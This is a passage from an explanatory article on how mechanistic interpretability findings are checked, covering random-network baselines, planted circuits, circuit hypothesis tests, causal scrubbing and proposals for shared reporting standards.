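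In the last experiment, the null networks keep the trained word vectors and have random weights only in the layers above them. The word vectors alone account for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, which falls to about 38% after the vectors pass through all the random layers. Pythia's trained layers improve on the random ones, so they learn something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

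BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and random layers preserve enough information about the words for a probe to detect this. The probe can't separate what the layers add from what was already in the words. A harder task, such as recognising sarcasm, might give a different answer.

The choice of null network determines what the comparison means. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered at all. Randomising everything except the word vectors tests whether the later layers add anything, and randomising a single block tests whether the finding depends on that block. Partly trained models can show when a mechanism appeared. Some choices are useless for some methods. For example, the paper's list includes rotating all the activations at random, but this would not change how well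 an ordinary linear probe can perform, because the probe's weights can compensate for the rotation.

Null networks help with only some of the ways in which a result can go wrong. The paper separates four.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the data, seed or settings, or comes from testing too many things | Repeated runs and statistical corrections |
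| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network badly | Report the error that remains |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | More varied interventions, or fewer allowed explanations |
| Mismatched claim | The method measures one thing and the researcher claims another | Null networks |

The BERT example combines the first and last failures. The correlations came from testing too many things, and the probe measured whether information was present, but the researcher wanted to know whether the network had computed it. The test cannot rule out non-identifiability, because a circuit containing only one of two routes to an answer could still easily beat every random network.

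### Is a random network really empty?

One objection to all these tests is that a random network may still contain something to describe. Adebayo and colleagues accept that an explanation unaffected by the weights might still describe something useful about the architecture. Heap and colleagues make a similar point about autoencoders, which may be correctly describing the simple structure that random layers pass on from the text; the feature for "trainers", for example, does respond to that word.

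This is a good reason not to call every result on a random network false, but it doesn't justify treating the same result as evidence of what a trained network learned. The autoencoder's description of the feature can be right even if the researcher's conclusion that the model has learned a concept is unsupported. How much the test weakens a claim therefore depends on the claim. If someone says only that a layer's activations contain information about parts of speech, finding that information in a random network too doesn't weaken the claim.

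A poor choice of null network can also make the test too easy. Training changes the size of a network's weights and activations, so a method might tell a trained network from an untrained one by that difference alone. Heap and colleagues addressed this by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, these networks were closer to the trained model than the model was at the start of training. A researcher who compared the trained model only with its starting state would have seen a larger gap on those measures and might have credited it to learned features.

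### When the measuring instrument is at fault

Methods can also miss something that is there. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that gave plausible but misleading numbers during research on what determines whether four open-weight models refuse harmful requests.

One test measured how much of the refusal direction's length falls within a three-dimensional subspace of the activation space that represents moral content. A low value would suggest that refusal has little to do with morality. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson applied the same measurement to moral directions that had not been used to define the subspace, and these scored between 0.40 and 0.47. For random directions drawn to match the normal variation in the activations, the 95th percentile was 0.557. The measurement therefore didn't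 distinguish moral directions from random ones, so a low value for refusal can't show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

The cause was the token position. At the position where refusal is determined, OLMo-3's activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. A random direction in 15 dimensions typically has about $\sqrt{3/15}$, or 0.45, of its length in any three of them, so a high score at that position is weak evidence.

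In another case the random directions were the problem. One coordinate of Qwen2.5-7B's activations accounted for 59% of their variation. Random directions drawn to match this pattern nearly all pointed along that coordinate, and their 95th-percentile score reached 0.92, so hardly anything could have scored clearly higher. Rescaling every coordinate to have the same variation mostly solved this. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar coordinate at the request's tokens but not at the token where it decides, so rescaling mattered only at some positions.

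An arithmetic check caught a third error. The contributions of a model's heads and MLP blocks to a direction should add up to the total that reaches the residual stream. In OLMo-3 they added up to 3.05 times the total, because the calculation left out the rescaling that the model applies to each block's output before adding it. The original check required only that the sum be at least 0.90 of the total, so the error passed. With the rescaling included, the ratio was 0.9999.

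The last two errors came from testing a model where its answer could hardly change. Reasoning that excused a harmful request changed none of seven refusals by GPT-OSS-20B, so its refusals seemed impossible to change. But it refused all seven requests very firmly, and stronger excuses later changed six out of ten. Llama and OLMo also seemed to differ greatly in whether they responded more to added harmful content or to its removal. Most of the difference disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson intervened at layer 12 instead of layer 16, by which point Llama's answer was already set.

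In the proposed routine, a researcher tries the measurement on cases with known effects, checks that the intervention changes some other outcome that it should change, calculates in advance the smallest effect that could be detected with the sample, and reports how close the model was to its final decision at the layer tested. The second step helps to explain erratic results. In Llama, swapping the content of requests changed refusals erratically but changed moral judgements consistently, so the swap was evidently working. The refusals were erratic because the model already refused nearly all of those requests.

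A comparison with random directions also overturned one of the project's own findings. Adding a direction for harmfulness had appeared to switch 23% of Llama's replies between refusing and complying. In a later test the direction switched none, while some random directions of the same length switched most of the borderline replies. All this evidence comes from one research programme, and each of the six errors appeared in only one or two of the four models, so nobody knows how common they are elsewhere. However, the checks take little effort, and without them several of the wrong numbers would have looked like discoveries.

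### Planting a mechanism

To test whether a method finds the algorithm a network uses, researchers need a network whose algorithm is known. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that converts a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program mentioned earlier outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled transformer, an MLP block marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head averages the marks. For y, x, z, x the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1, and their average is 1/2. Because the compiler set the weights, we know which components carry out each step.

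Researchers can then score a method by comparing its circuit with the true one. Suppose the true circuit has 4 of a network's 20 edges, and a method keeps 5 edges, including 3 of the true ones. It has found 75% of the true edges and wrongly kept 2 of the other 16, or 12.5%. A stricter or looser threshold for keeping edges gives a different pair of percentages, and plotting all the pairs gives a curve. The area under the curve is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen other edge, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score treats all edges alike, although Hanna and colleagues found that missing a single one can make a circuit useless.

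Compiled weights look quite different from trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small trained transformers that implement known circuits, mostly taken from Tracr programs. The training rewards a network when swapping activations between runs has the effect expected from the program. It also penalises any influence from nodes outside the circuit, because an earlier method without this penalty failed to produce the intended circuits.

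On these networks, Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge search was substantially better at finding the true circuits than methods that learn a mask over nodes or edges, and about as good as a faster gradient-based method. The poor result for learned masks fits the evidence from pruning, where a masked network can perform a task by a route that the full model doesn't use. Both routes might look equally good in an ordinary language model, but researchers can identify the wrong one here because they know the true circuit.

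*InterpBench* argues that a method that can't find the circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results in large ones. That is usually a sensible assumption, but a method can also fail because the test is flawed, as Miller and colleagues showed when they corrected Conmy and colleagues' comparison on a compiled network. Success is also limited evidence, because each *InterpBench* network has only one circuit, while a language model runs a huge number through the same components.

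### Planting features

Korznikov and colleagues planted features for autoencoders in the same way. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, then looked among the learned features for a close match to each planted one.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four types found only 7% to 9% of the planted features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, which allows the same number of active features on every input, found 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9%. One of the other types found 3 out of 3,200 and still reproduced about two thirds of the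 variation.

Autoencoders can do much better on an easier version of the test. Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, or two per dimension instead of 32, and found that an autoencoder could recover them almost perfectly with the right settings. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of features per dimension, and nobody knows what that number is in a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues made their features activate independently of one another, which real features don't do, and they expect a more realistic test to be even harder.

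### Planted circuits with almost no interactions

A more serious weakness of compiled networks, as tests of methods that study one component at a time, is that their components often don't interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction effects, the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the others, in all 129 Tracr programs in the *InterpBench* repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

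The compiler causes this by giving each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable. Each step reads only the variables it needs, so patching a component changes only the steps that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those steps also uses something else that differs between the two inputs. This can happen in a program that compares two counts, but it doesn't happen in the program that averages marks, because nothing else feeds into the average.

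In such a network, noising and denoising give the same score for each component, so a method needs only one of them. Compiled programs also don't need backups for steps that already work. In GPT-2, by contrast, interactions put one of the three name movers almost last when components were ranked by noising. A method could underrate components this way in every real model and still get a perfect score on most of the compiled programs.

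Vaidyanathan and colleagues report this count only for the compiled programs, not for the 86 trained networks in *InterpBench*. Those networks respond to interventions as the programs do, so they probably have few interactions too, though training may have added some. Failing on a network without interactions is still a bad sign for a method. Success would mean more if researchers reported it separately for the 30 programs with interactions, or deliberately added an OR gate or a backup.

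### Scoring methods on trained models

The *MIB* benchmark from Mueller and colleagues uses trained language models, which have many interactions but no known circuit to compare with. It scores circuits for faithfulness and also tests whether a method can locate a variable that the researcher already expects the model to use. This second test swaps the variable's value between inputs and checks the effect on the answer. The results support methods that estimate each component's effect on the output, but cast doubt on autoencoder features for locating such variables.

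The tests on random networks make this doubt more important, because they show that autoencoder features can score well for being easy to describe without reflecting anything a model learned. *MIB* tests something more specific, whether the features can be used to locate a researcher's variable in the model. A poor result could still mean that the model doesn't use that variable, but this is less likely if another method locates it in the same model.

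*MIB* is more vulnerable when it scores circuits, because a method can raise its faithfulness score with a circuit that performs the task well by the wrong mechanism. A learned mask that found such a circuit would score well on *MIB*, whereas *InterpBench* would count the extra edges as errors. Doing well on both shows that a method can find the right parts of a simple network and can cope with a realistic one, but neither benchmark can confirm that it found the right parts of the realistic one.

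## How is a proposed circuit checked in practice?

Tests on planted circuits and random networks show how far to trust a search method. A circuit that the method finds in a trained language model still has to be checked individually, with no known answer to compare it with. The order of the checks matters because later ones are hard to interpret if an earlier one has failed.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* applies most of these checks to the same circuits. It studies how four language models choose between living and non-living nouns. A model should favour words such as "officer" after "The victim was examined by the", and a non-living cause after "The victim was blinded by the".

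### Stating the claim

A claim about a circuit should specify the model, the behaviour, the prompts, the measure and the level of detail. The animacy circuits consist of edges, so the tests should ablate edges, because a node test would leave connections outside the circuit active. The measure is the average logit of more than 400 living nouns minus that of a similar number of non-living ones. All the living nouns are words for people, so the circuits may not apply to animals.

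The claim is also limited to prompts that the models handled correctly. To count as correct, a model had to favour living nouns on one prompt of a pair and non-living nouns on the other, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. GPT-2 small succeeded on 4,721 of 9,532 pairs, and each of the four models succeeded on 45% to 50%. The study dropped the other pairs, so the circuits can't explain why the models failed on them.

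### Sufficiency and necessity

To test sufficiency, the study ran each model on the non-living prompt, gave selected edges their activations from the living prompt, and measured how much of the difference between the two prompts this restored. It added edges in order of estimated importance until they restored 85%. This took 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. Because the search was set to stop at 85%, the informative results are the circuit's size and how well it does on prompt pairs that the search did not use.

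The study tested necessity by removing edges from the full model. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models, while removing other sets of 20 did much less damage. One of the most important edges runs from the input to the first MLP block. GPT-2 also needs that block for indirect object identification, so cutting this edge may damage many unrelated abilities. The test therefore shows that the models need these edges for the task, but not that the edges are used only for it.

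### Comparing with random circuits of the same size

A high score is weak evidence for a circuit if most circuits of the same size would score as well. In the animacy study, random sets of edges restored 86 to 94 percentage points less than the chosen ones. The gap is much smaller in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026), which studies a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. Rai and Ganguly looked for the attention heads that separate jets produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons.

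They measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind. The full model scores 0.979. They zero-ablated each of 16 heads in turn and kept the six that mattered most. With the other ten set to zero, the model scored 0.953. They then tested 200 random sets of six heads, which had a mean AUC of 0.869 and a standard deviation of 0.125. Eight of the 200 scored at least 0.953. The p-value uses the same formula as the comparison with null networks:

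$$p = \frac{1 + 8}{200 + 1} = \frac{9}{201} \approx 0.045.$$

Six heads chosen at random would do this well about 4.5% of the time. Rai and Ganguly were right to get this figure by counting rather than from the mean and standard deviation, because the random scores don't follow a bell curve. Several are below 0.65, and none can exceed 1. The circuit is only (0.953 − 0.869)/0.125, or 0.67, standard deviations above the mean, which would give a p-value of about 0.25 if the distribution were bell-shaped.

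The result is just below the usual 5% threshold. If ten random sets had matched the circuit instead of eight, $p$ would have been 0.055. There are only 8,008 possible sets of six heads, so a researcher with enough computing time could test them all and find the circuit's exact rank.

Eight out of 200 is 4%, which suggests that about 320 of the 8,008 sets do at least as well as this circuit (perhaps 150 to 600, allowing for sampling error). The p-value gives no reason to prefer this circuit to the others that do as well. Rai and Ganguly accept that its performance is not unique, but argue that its heads also fit a simple account in which some heads produce a signal, others relay it and one reads it out.

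The baseline may also be too easy to beat. One head in the first layer scores 0.868 on its own, about the same as an average random set of six. A random set includes this head 37.5% of the time, so about 75 of the 200 sets would have included it. If all eight sets that matched the circuit were among those 75, a comparison restricted to them would give $p$ = 9/76, or 0.12. The circuit's advantage over random sets might then come mostly from this one head. Comparing the circuit only with random sets that include this head would show whether the circuit's other five heads are better than average.

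Comparing a circuit with random ones cannot reveal a mistake in the other experiments. Rai and Ganguly report strong redundancy between heads in the same layer, because removing two together did far less damage than their separate effects would suggest. Their totals imply that removing two first-layer heads separately lowers the logit difference by 1.51 and 0.73, yet removing both lowers it by 0.73. In all four same-layer pairs, the joint effect equals the effect of removing just one of the heads, to within rounding. The code would produce exactly this pattern if it restored the first head when it ablated the second. No pair from different layers shows the pattern, so the evidence for redundancy needs rechecking.

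### New prompts and matched negatives

The animacy study tested its circuits on sentences from another dataset, first with the original nouns as possible answers and then with names of people and things. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | New sentences: full model | New sentences: circuit | New sentences and names: full model | New sentences and names: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
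| Gemma 3 4B | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The circuits for GPT-2 and Llama handled new sentences well, but Qwen's circuit did not, perhaps because it is much smaller. When both the sentences and the answers changed, every circuit did badly, although the full models still did well. GPT-2's circuit preferred the wrong kind of name 95% of the time. The circuits therefore contain only part of what the models use to handle animacy.

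Testing prompts on which the circuit should have no effect is just as important. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes "mechanistic unit tests" for this purpose, named after the small automatic tests that programmers write for each part of a program. A proposed mechanism should keep working when the wording changes in irrelevant ways, fail on *matched negatives* (similar prompts that lack the relevant property), leave other abilities intact, and do better than simple alternatives of the same size.

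Suppose a researcher finds a feature that seems to represent praise, because strengthening it makes a model more likely to call "The film was good" a positive review. Strengthening it should have the same effect on "The movie was good". The feature should be inactive on "The film was not good". If it is just as active there, it may respond only to the word "good", which the original test could not have revealed.

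To measure side effects, the researcher varies the strength of the intervention and plots its effect on the target behaviour against the damage to everything else. Two interventions might both shift the target by 3 logits, while the damage on unrelated text is 0.2 for one and 2 for the other. For the animacy circuits, this test would show whether removing the top 20 edges damages only the choice between living and non-living nouns. The evidence for the proposal so far comes only from a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2. In these studies, testing only the target behaviour missed failures involving particular words and negation.

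### Looking at individual prompts

An intervention can have the expected effect on average but no effect, or the opposite effect, on many prompts. For example, an intervention that raises the logit difference by 3 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 30 raises it by 1.8 on average. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two such cases.

In one case, an autoencoder feature seemed important for indirect object identification across the whole dataset, but its activations showed that it took part only when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In another, researchers tested a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to push its answers one way. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as the vector grew stronger, but the vector had the opposite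 effect on a significant fraction of the examples.

The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, and measuring how much of the variance is explained by a suspected factor, such as the order of the names. It also warns against trying many factors until one fits, or removing awkward examples until the results look consistent.

Grouping the inputs can reveal a similar problem in the jet tagger. Keeping only the six heads lowers AUC by 0.027 over all jets. But when Rai and Ganguly divided the jets into three groups by mass, AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.09 within each group. Jets from top quarks tend to be heavier, so the six heads probably preserve the easy distinction by mass better than the rest of the computation.

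### Repeating the search

The animacy study repeated its search with three different samples of prompts. The circuits reached the same faithfulness at the same size, and overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. This is reassuring, because Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. But all three searches used the same method and sentence template, so another method or template might still find different edges.

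The overlap expected by chance depends on the circuits' size. If two circuits each keep a random 70% of a model's components, they share 49% of the components and together cover 91%, which gives an overlap of 0.54. An overlap of 0.8 would be much less impressive for circuits of that size than for circuits that keep 2%.

Training new models tests whether a finding applies beyond one network. Rai and Ganguly trained five models and report that the same six heads mattered most in each. This is suspicious, because heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training. If the models had started from independent random weights, the chance of the most important first-layer head being in the same position in all five would be 1 in 256. The runs may have shared their starting weights, in which case the agreement is little evidence that the finding would hold in a new network. Bali and colleagues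 avoided this problem by matching heads by what they attended to rather than by position.

### Hypothesis tests on six published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns several of these checks into statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers reject if the data would be very unlikely under it. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect, so a circuit passes if the data don't justify rejecting that hypothesis.

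The *equivalence* test compares the circuit's score $s(C)$ with the model's score $s(M)$ on each prompt. If the circuit is a good copy, each should do better about half the time. The null hypothesis is

$$\left|P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1,$$

so the circuit should beat the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is always very slightly worse will fail, and one that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest will pass.

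The *independence* test removes the circuit from the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffle one set across prompts many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.

The *minimality* test looks for unnecessary edges. To decide what counts as a negligible effect, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The null hypothesis for each original edge is that removing it changes the score more than removing at least 90% of the added edges does. The circuit fails if they can reject this hypothesis for any edge after correcting for the number of edges tested.

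The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four from trained models. The percentages in the table show how often each circuit outperformed the full model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" tokens (compiled) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Induction, in a two-layer model | Fails (3%) | Passes | Passes |
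| Indirect object identification | Fails (24%) | Fails | Fails |
| Completing a range of years | Fails (7%) | Fails | Fails |
| Python documentation, in a four-layer model | Fails (10%) | Fails | Unclear |

The main text of *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* lists the documentation circuit as minimal, but the appendix says that it fails the minimality test because fewer than half of its edges have a significant effect. Removing about 20% of the edges in the indirect object identification circuit, or about half of those in the circuit for years, has little effect on faithfulness.

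A circuit that fails a strict test can still be useful, so Shi and colleagues also compare each circuit with 100 random ones. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits, and rejecting it at the 5% level requires beating at least 96 of the 100. The circuits for indirect object identification and years passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The other two passed against random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

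A random circuit that contains 90% of the model's edges is easier to beat than its size suggests, because it can still miss edges the task needs. If the task needs 100 particular edges and the random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it will include all 100 only about 0.003% of the time. Beating such circuits shows that the published circuits contain edges that matter, but it is weak evidence that they describe the whole mechanism.

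In the test for necessity, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But when the replacement activations came from other prompts, removing the circuit for indirect object identification or for years also did more damage than removing the whole model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern among attention heads. Shi and colleagues no longer saw it when they used zero ablation, and they conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

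A circuit can also pass the strict tests because there is too little data to reject the null hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The induction dataset has only 40 sequences, so the induction circuit could have passed the independence test partly because the sample was small.

### Testing a whole hypothesis with causal scrubbing

A circuit identifies which parts of a model matter, but a full explanation also describes what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced a way to test both together. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a quantitative test of what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it.

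The researcher writes the explanation as a simple graph of steps and pairs each step with a part of the model. If the explanation is right, two kinds of replacement should not hurt the model's performance. The researcher can replace a paired part's activation with its activation on any other input for which the step has the same value, and can replace the activation of anything the explanation treats as irrelevant with its activation on a random input. The researcher works backwards from the output, makes as many of these replacements at once as the explanation allows, and then measures the model's performance.

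Redwood applied this to a small transformer that decides whether a string of round brackets is balanced. They proposed that two heads, 1.0 and 2.0, check that the string starts with "(" and contains equal numbers of "(" and ")", while head 2.1 checks that the depth never falls below zero. Suppose the input is the balanced string "(())". We can replace the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with their outputs on "())(", which passes the first check, and the output of head 2.1 with its output on "((((", which passes the second. Neither replacement string is balanced, but if the explanation is right, the model should still classify the input as balanced.

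The researchers scored each explanation by how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_\text{scrubbed} - L_\text{model}}{L_\text{random} - L_\text{model}},$$

where $L_\text{random}$ is the loss when the model's outputs are matched with labels at random. The broad claims recovered 88% to 93% of the loss. A more detailed explanation recovered 72%, so some of its details were wrong or incomplete.

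Even 72% can sound better than it is. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, whereas a model that always gave a probability of 26%, the share of strings that were balanced, would have a loss of only 0.573. The percentage looks high because $L_\text{random}$ is much worse than 1.22, at a little over 4 if the intact model's loss is close to zero. The intact model is very confident, so its outputs are heavily penalised when matched with the wrong labels. Because confident errors add so much to the loss, a scrubbed model can be right much more often than chance and still have a higher loss than a constant guess. One of the researchers therefore considered the explanation meaningful despite the poor loss.

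The method also tests only whether a part groups the inputs as the explanation predicts, not what the groups mean. An explanation that a part detects numbers above 3 would pass even if the part actually detects numbers that are not above 3, because both split the inputs into the same groups. Redwood Research acknowledge that the test cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. Vague explanations also have an advantage because they allow fewer replacements. For example, the claim that the whole model performs the task explains nothing but would pass perfectly.

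The scrubbed model can also have the same loss as the original but give different answers. If the right answer is 5, outputs of 4 and 6 have the same squared error. Comparing the two models' outputs directly would reveal the change.

### When the checks disagree

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of sufficiency on circuits from six models and two tasks. The first test replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, and the second set them to zero. All twelve circuits scored at least 0.91 on the first test, but scores on the second ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for indirect object identification scored 1.00 on the first test and 0.24 on the second.

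The disagreement was more serious for a small Qwen model's circuit for refusing harmful requests. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with corrupted ones, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. When they were set to zero, it favoured complying with harmful requests. Someone who saw only the first result might expect to preserve refusals by protecting this circuit while removing other parts of the model, but doing so could weaken refusals.

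Overlap with a previously published circuit doesn't settle such disputes. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, one search recovered two thirds of the known heads and scored 1.00 with corrupted activations but 0.22 with zeros. Another search recovered none of the known heads but scored 0.89 with corrupted activations and 1.00 with zeros. Its lack of overlap doesn't show that it found a different mechanism, because 12 of its 15 most important components were MLP blocks, which the published list of heads leaves out. Both circuits also keep about 70% of the model's components, so neither is a very specific explanation.

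Averaging conflicting scores would be a mistake, because each test supports a different claim. A high score with corrupted activations shows that the circuit carries the difference between two prompts when the rest of the network still supplies ordinary activations. A high score with zeroed activations shows that the circuit works alone. If a circuit is meant for a practical use, the best check may be to try it for that purpose. When Seth and colleagues removed the components that each method ranked lowest, methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve the model's accuracy less well (a rank correlation of −0.78 across ten methods).

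### Cost, and the risk of optimising for a check

Most of these checks take little computing time on small models. Shi and colleagues' software can test hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card. The time needed to repeat a search depends on the method. In Seth and colleagues' runs on GPT-2 small, finding and testing a circuit took 87 seconds with one gradient-based method and 55 minutes with the edge-by-edge search, so 100 repeats would take about two and a half hours and nearly four days, respectively. Causal scrubbing can be slower because it traces each path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows quickly with depth. Good matched negatives also take human effort because someone has to think of what else the circuit might be detecting.

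A check becomes weaker evidence once researchers use it to choose the circuit. If 20 worthless circuits each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. An automatic search may try far more than 20. It can also find circuits that pass because of a weakness in the test. Pruning, for example, found circuits that passed ordinary ablation tests but failed adversarial ones. Shi and colleagues warn that their own tests could be misused in this way, giving users false confidence in a circuit.

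The simplest protection is to keep some prompts and at least one kind of test out of the search, and to choose the thresholds before seeing the results. Researchers should also report how many circuits and settings they tried. If a circuit fails and they change it, they need new data for the next test.

### Current practice and proposed guidelines

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often published studies run these checks, but the available evidence suggests that practice is uneven. In 2022, Redwood Research wrote that recent work generally relied on ad hoc methods to evaluate explanations, and *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025) makes a similar complaint about how researchers define an explanation. Seth and colleagues compared their software with six other libraries and found that none of the others supported more than about two of their six kinds of check. They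 have an interest in that result, but if it is right, the lack of tools would make the checks less common.

Studies also differ in which checks they use. Rai and Ganguly compared their circuit with random ones, which many researchers don't do, but they say they did not run a true test of minimality.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field needs shared guidelines because it has no widely enforced standard. The guidelines they suggest include testing on new and counterfactual inputs, using random or complete samples instead of hand-picked ones, reporting negative results, and running methods on null baselines such as random networks. They present these as a starting point for researchers to revise as they learn what works, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

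Their larger proposal is that review continue after publication. An open platform would collect replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and record which assumptions and results each claim depends on. Lan and colleagues give the example of two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in their experiments had prevented a direct comparison of the results. A checklist applied to each paper separately could easily have missed this.
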